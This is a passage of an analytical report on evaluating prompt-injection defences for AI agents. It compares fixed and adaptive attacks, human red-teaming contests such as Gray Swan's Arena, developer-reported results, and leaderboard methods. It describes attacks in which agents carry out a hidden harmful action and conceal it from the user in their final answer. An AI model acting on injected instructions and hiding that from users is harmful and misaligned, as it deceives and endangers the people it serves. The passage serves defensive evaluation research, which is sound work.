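PIGuard's mean rate is 14.0%, which is 4.75 points above the overall mean of 9.25%; this is its defence effect. The mean rate under AutoDojo is 17.2%, which gives a protocol effect of 7.95 points. Adding both effects to the overall mean predicts a rate of 21.95% for PIGuard under AutoDojo. The actual rate is 28.0%, so the interaction is 6.05 points. Equivalently, switching to AutoDojo raises PIGuard's rate by 28.0 points and DRIFT's by 3.8, and these increases differ by 24.2 points, four times the interaction term.

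PIGuard looks better under the fixed attack, whereas DRIFT looks better under AutoDojo. The ranking reverses because the interaction between defence and protocol is larger than the defence effect. Without that interaction, changing the protocol would shift both defences' attack success rates equally and leave the ranking unchanged. Across all ten defences that Ma and colleagues tested on GPT-4o-mini, switching to AutoDojo raised the attack success rate by an average of 5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of about 11 points across defences.

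The interaction also depends on the model inside the agent.

| Agent's model | PIGuard, fixed → AutoDojo | DRIFT, fixed → AutoDojo | Difference of differences | Does the ranking reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% → 28.0% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 24.2 points | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.0% → 10.5% | 1.3% → 2.8% | 9.0 points | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.0% → 5.1% | 0.3% → 1.0% | 4.4 points | Yes |
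| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% → 0.8% | 0.3% → 1.5% | −0.4 points | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% → 4.6% | 3.9% → 9.0% | −0.5 points | No |

Even this comparison is not perfectly crossed. To save money, Ma and colleagues developed their attacks on DRIFT against a version that used a cheaper model to check the agent's steps, then measured success against the version that used GPT-4o. PIGuard was the same in both stages. An attacker who practised on the tested version of DRIFT might do better, so the true interaction may be smaller than 24.2 points. However, the attack success rate against DRIFT on GPT-4o-mini would have to rise from 6.4% to above 28% to undo the reversal there.

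### Changing one part at a time

AutoDojo differs from the fixed attack in both its method and its number of attempts. Ma and colleagues separated the two by giving four earlier adaptive attacks the same number of trial runs as AutoDojo, which is fewer than those attacks normally use. The best of the four succeeded against PIGuard in 18.1% of cases and against DataFilter in 5.7%. AutoDojo's rates were 28.0% and 33.4%, so DataFilter was the stronger defence against the earlier attacks but the weaker one against AutoDojo. Two adaptive tests with the same budget can therefore rank defences differently. Changing only the language model that writes AutoDojo's attacks had much less effect, with success rates against PIGuard between 24.9% and 28.0% for three models.

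The choice of tasks can affect the results as much as the choice of attack. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives prompt-injection results for eleven models on two sets of tasks, based on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, using the same agent software throughout. Reflection's own model, Beam, and Meta's Muse Glimmer had almost equal rates on the first set, at 3.1% and 3.0%. On the second, Beam's rate was 3.6% and Muse Glimmer's was 17.0%.

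Many published comparisons change several parts of the test at once. For example, He and colleagues ran fixed and adaptive attacks on different cases. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, a human attack counted as successful only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, while an automated attack only needed the agent to complete the attacker's task. The human contestants still did better than the search attack under the stricter rule, so their real advantage was probably larger than reported.

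Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single prompts and with longer conversations, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning failed 34.1% of the time on single prompts and 88.3% in conversations, while the failure rate of Amazon's Nova Micro fell from 64.9% to 30.9%. The effect of the test format therefore depended heavily on the model, but the conversations presumably differed from the single prompts in content as well as length, so the number of turns may not be the only cause.

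### Separate attackers and defenders

A crossed design can reveal that a defence suits one protocol, but having different people build and evaluate defences makes it harder to fit a defence to the protocol in the first place. The evaluators publish the threat model before anyone builds a defence, so developers can't choose one that their defence happens to satisfy. The evaluators also keep the test attacks secret from developers, much as Gilmer and colleagues wanted to hold back some families of image changes. The attackers, however, may know everything about the defence.

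An early competition of this kind took place at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2017. Some teams submitted attacks on image classifiers and others submitted defences, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. Using independent attackers made the comparison fairer, but it did not strengthen the threat model, because the attackers had no direct access to the defences. The winning defence cleaned each picture before classifying it. In 2018, Athalye and Carlini attacked a published version with full knowledge of how it worked and reduced its accuracy to 0%.

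At the 2024 SaTML conference, teams built defences to stop a language model from revealing a secret, then tried to extract the secrets that other teams' defences protected. Attackers could adapt to each defence through conversation, and every defence failed at least once.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The contest NIST described, in which more than 400 people attacked 13 models, was the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. The security company Gray Swan ran the contest with sponsorship from AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. Its 41 scenarios covered agents that use ordinary tools, write code or operate a graphical interface.

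Each participant could see the conversation so far, knew which action the agent had to take, and wrote text for one marked place. In most scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and give a final answer that hid it from the user. A program checked the action and a language model graded the answer. The organisers gave the models different random names for each participant, so nobody could choose a target by reputation. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers.

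Participants made 271,588 distinct attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. After seeing the agent's response, they asked for a verdict on only 67,634 attempts. Dividing by that number instead gives a success rate of 12.8%, so the counting rule alone changes the result fourfold. Per attempt, the success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini failed at least once in all 37.

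The organisers did not test all the models under the same conditions. They turned off extended reasoning for most models but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and three models that cannot process images skipped the graphical scenarios. Without those scenarios, Gemini would still have had the highest rate, but by a much smaller margin.

Dziemian and colleagues then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. In this static test, Qwen3 VL (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%) were more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Pro (45%), although Gemini had been the weakest against live attackers. Opus remained the strongest, at 2.5%.

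The result of a static test also depends on which model its attacks were collected against. The 44 attacks in this collection that had broken Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A benchmark made only from those attacks would have given Opus a perfect score, and using more of them would not have corrected that score.

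The organisers published their test environment but withheld most of the attacks. They released 95 attacks on Qwen, which are of little use for testing strong models because they had failed against every closed model. Participating developers received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones, while the UK institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, received everything. If a later benchmark reuses the withheld attacks, a developer may therefore already have trained on some of them.

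Rewards can influence what attackers look for. The Arena required them to conceal the attack, while the contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* paid $200 for the shortest successful text in each challenge. A defence might do well against short attacks and badly against concealed ones, or the reverse. So two human competitions with different prizes are different protocols, even if they use the same agents.

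### What developers report about outside tests

Developers increasingly include outside tests in their system cards, the documents that describe a model's risks and safeguards. Gray Swan appears in eleven of these cards, according to Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. Some outside testing happens early enough to affect a release. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that an earlier Gray Swan competition, in March and April 2025, included several unreleased models among its 22 targets.

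Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the best results in a published comparison on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives its attack success rate as 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for 15. The rate for 15 attempts was 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Reporting the number of attempts makes these figures much more informative than a single rate. But if the 1,130 attacks are a fixed collection, this is still a static test, and the Qwen example shows how much the results of such a test depend on which models the attacks originally broke.

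Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browsing agent. Attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time without additional safeguards, and none succeeded in the 129 scenarios with safeguards. If the scenarios were independent, this result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

OpenAI trains defending models alongside an automatic attacker it developed, called GPT-Red. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which learned from GPT-Red's attacks, failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attempts, in which the attacker writes to the model rather than planting text in data. That figure is hard to compare with the 20.0% from the Gray Swan benchmark because the access, number of attempts and attacks all differ. But the low figure comes from testing the model against an attacker that helped to train it, and Carlini and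 colleagues had warned image researchers against relying on that kind of test.

GPT-Red seems to be a strong attacker. On a replica of the Arena, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios that it had not trained on, while human attackers succeeded in a small share of them. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal to stop others from using its attacks, so outside researchers can't run it on rival defences. Doing so would show whether GPT-5.6 Sol is robust in general or has mainly adapted to GPT-Red.

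Reflection reports both internal and outside tests of Beam. The outside tests include Gray Swan's automatic attacker, a version of the Arena and a public challenge with rewards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* warns against comparing the internal results with public AgentDojo or AgentDyn scores, because Reflection used its own agent software. Beam did worse than several rival models on the internal tests. Attacks succeeded against it 3.1% and 3.6% of the time on the two sets of tasks, compared with less than 1% on both for those rivals.

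### Limiting what a leaderboard reveals

Hiding the attacks does not completely prevent developers from tuning defences to them. A developer who submits a hundred versions of a defence and keeps every change that raises the score is fitting the defence to the hidden attacks. Two methods published in 2015 limit how much developers can learn from repeated scores on ordinary machine-learning tests.

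The reusable holdout, proposed by Dwork and colleagues, compares a public set of examples with a hidden one. Suppose a filter blocks 98% of the public attack prompts. If it blocks about as many of the hidden ones, the organisers return the public figure, which the developer already knows. If it blocks only 70% of the hidden ones, they return roughly 70%, with some random noise, and deduct one from a budget. When the budget runs out, they need new hidden examples. For a fixed level of accuracy, the budget can grow roughly with the square of the number of hidden examples. (The full method also adds noise to the threshold for deciding whether two figures agree.)

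Blum and Hardt's Ladder method is simpler. The leaderboard announces a new score only when a submission beats the best previous one by more than a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so a developer who makes small random changes learns almost nothing. With $k$ submissions and $n$ examples, and ignoring constants, the error in the best score is at most of the order of

$$
\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.
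$$

For 1,000 models and 10,000 images, the worst-case bound on the error is about 12 percentage points, compared with about 32 when developers see every score. For ten defences and AutoDojo's 389 attack cases, the bound is about 28 points, which is too large to distinguish most of the defences. Evidence from Kaggle suggests that actual errors are often much smaller.

Both methods assume that organisers can score each example separately and that the hidden examples are a random sample from a fixed distribution. Evaluation with a program like AutoAttack roughly meets these assumptions, because it attacks each image independently by the same procedure. The methods can then limit sampling error, but not the error from weak attacks.

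Results are less independent when an attacker adapts across examples. AutoDojo writes one text for several user requests, so whether an attack works on one request depends partly on the others. The 389 cases also reuse the same 57 user tasks and 21 attackers' tasks, so they provide less evidence than 389 independent cases would.

Leaderboard scores also stop being comparable if the organisers improve the attack after seeing each new defence. The previous best score comes from an older, weaker attack, so a new defence may score lower even if it is more robust, and the Ladder would then keep showing the old score. To compare the defences fairly, the organisers would have to run the new attack on the earlier entries too, which brings back the crossed design and the extra evaluations it requires.

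### Tests and defences from the same researchers

Several recent papers introduce both a test and a defence that does well on it. He et al. produced the comparison of fixed and adaptive attacks, and also RETA, the defence with the lowest attack success rates in it. They left out system-level defences such as CaMeL, arguing that a fair test would need different tasks. Li and Liu created NotInject and a classifier that did well on it, and CAPTURE also combines a benchmark with a defence.

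The same overlap can exist across papers. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses AutoDojo's attacks to compare its defence with eleven others, and four of the five researchers also worked on AutoDojo. For each task, the defence uses the user's request to decide which sources may supply the values in a sensitive action. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, *ROPE* reports that attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time and that the agent completed 36.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 18.3% with DRIFT.

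The overlap does not prove bias, because researchers who know why existing defences fail are well placed to build a better one. Two of AutoDojo's developers also worked on PIGuard, AutoDojo's most prominent example of a defence that fails, which is some evidence against favouritism. The same two worked on DRIFT, so they had a stake in both defences in the worked example above.

Bias can also be unintentional, because researchers naturally spend more time configuring their own defence than someone else's. CaMeL needs security policies written for each set of tasks, so Ma and colleagues did not run it on AgentDyn, which leaves an empty cell in the crossed table. They cite an earlier evaluation in which CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks, but a group that wrote suitable policies might get a very different result.

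The two papers also report different results for ROPE. In the AutoDojo paper, the fixed attack succeeded against ROPE 2.1% of the time and AutoDojo succeeded 2.9% of the time, while the agent completed 43.3% of ordinary AgentDyn tasks. The later paper reports fewer successful attacks and lower usefulness for ROPE, although the usefulness figures for DRIFT, Progent and the undefended agent are identical in both papers. A stricter version of ROPE could explain this pattern, but so could variation between runs, since the difference in usefulness is only four tasks out of 60. An independent group could determine which explanation is right by running both versions under one protocol, with each rival defence configured by its own developers.

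### Secrecy and the shortage of evaluators

Independent groups may find such checks difficult when the attacks are secret. Someone who doubts the Arena's results can run new attacks in its public environment, but can't check most of the original attacks for judging errors or near-duplicates. Dziemian and colleagues offer to run the full benchmark on request, which lets researchers test a new model but not audit the attacks. Several co-authors work for developers whose models were tested. Their involvement gave the organisers useful knowledge of real systems, but it is another reason for an independent audit.

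Outside evaluators are also scarce. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that most public data on model safety still comes from developers' own tests. It describes a set of 17 benchmarks that Gray Swan launched to collect independent results. Gray Swan also ran the Arena and tested models for Anthropic and Reflection, so agreement among these results is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated evaluators, because a gap in the company's methods could affect all of them.

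Gray Swan also has commercial interests in the field. Forbes BiH reports that it works for most leading developers, uses data from its competitions to train its own attack and defence products, and has a co-founder on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the reporting. Two Google models did best in the tracker's prompt-injection results, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, so the ranking does not obviously favour OpenAI.

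Organisers could reduce the drawbacks of secrecy by publishing attacks once a new edition has replaced them. They could also run a few old models in each new edition, so that readers can tell whether lower scores come from a harder test or a weaker model. Dziemian and colleagues plan to update their benchmark every quarter, which would make both steps possible. But publishing retired attacks is risky because some keep working for a long time and across many systems. One family of nearly identical attacks in the Arena worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.
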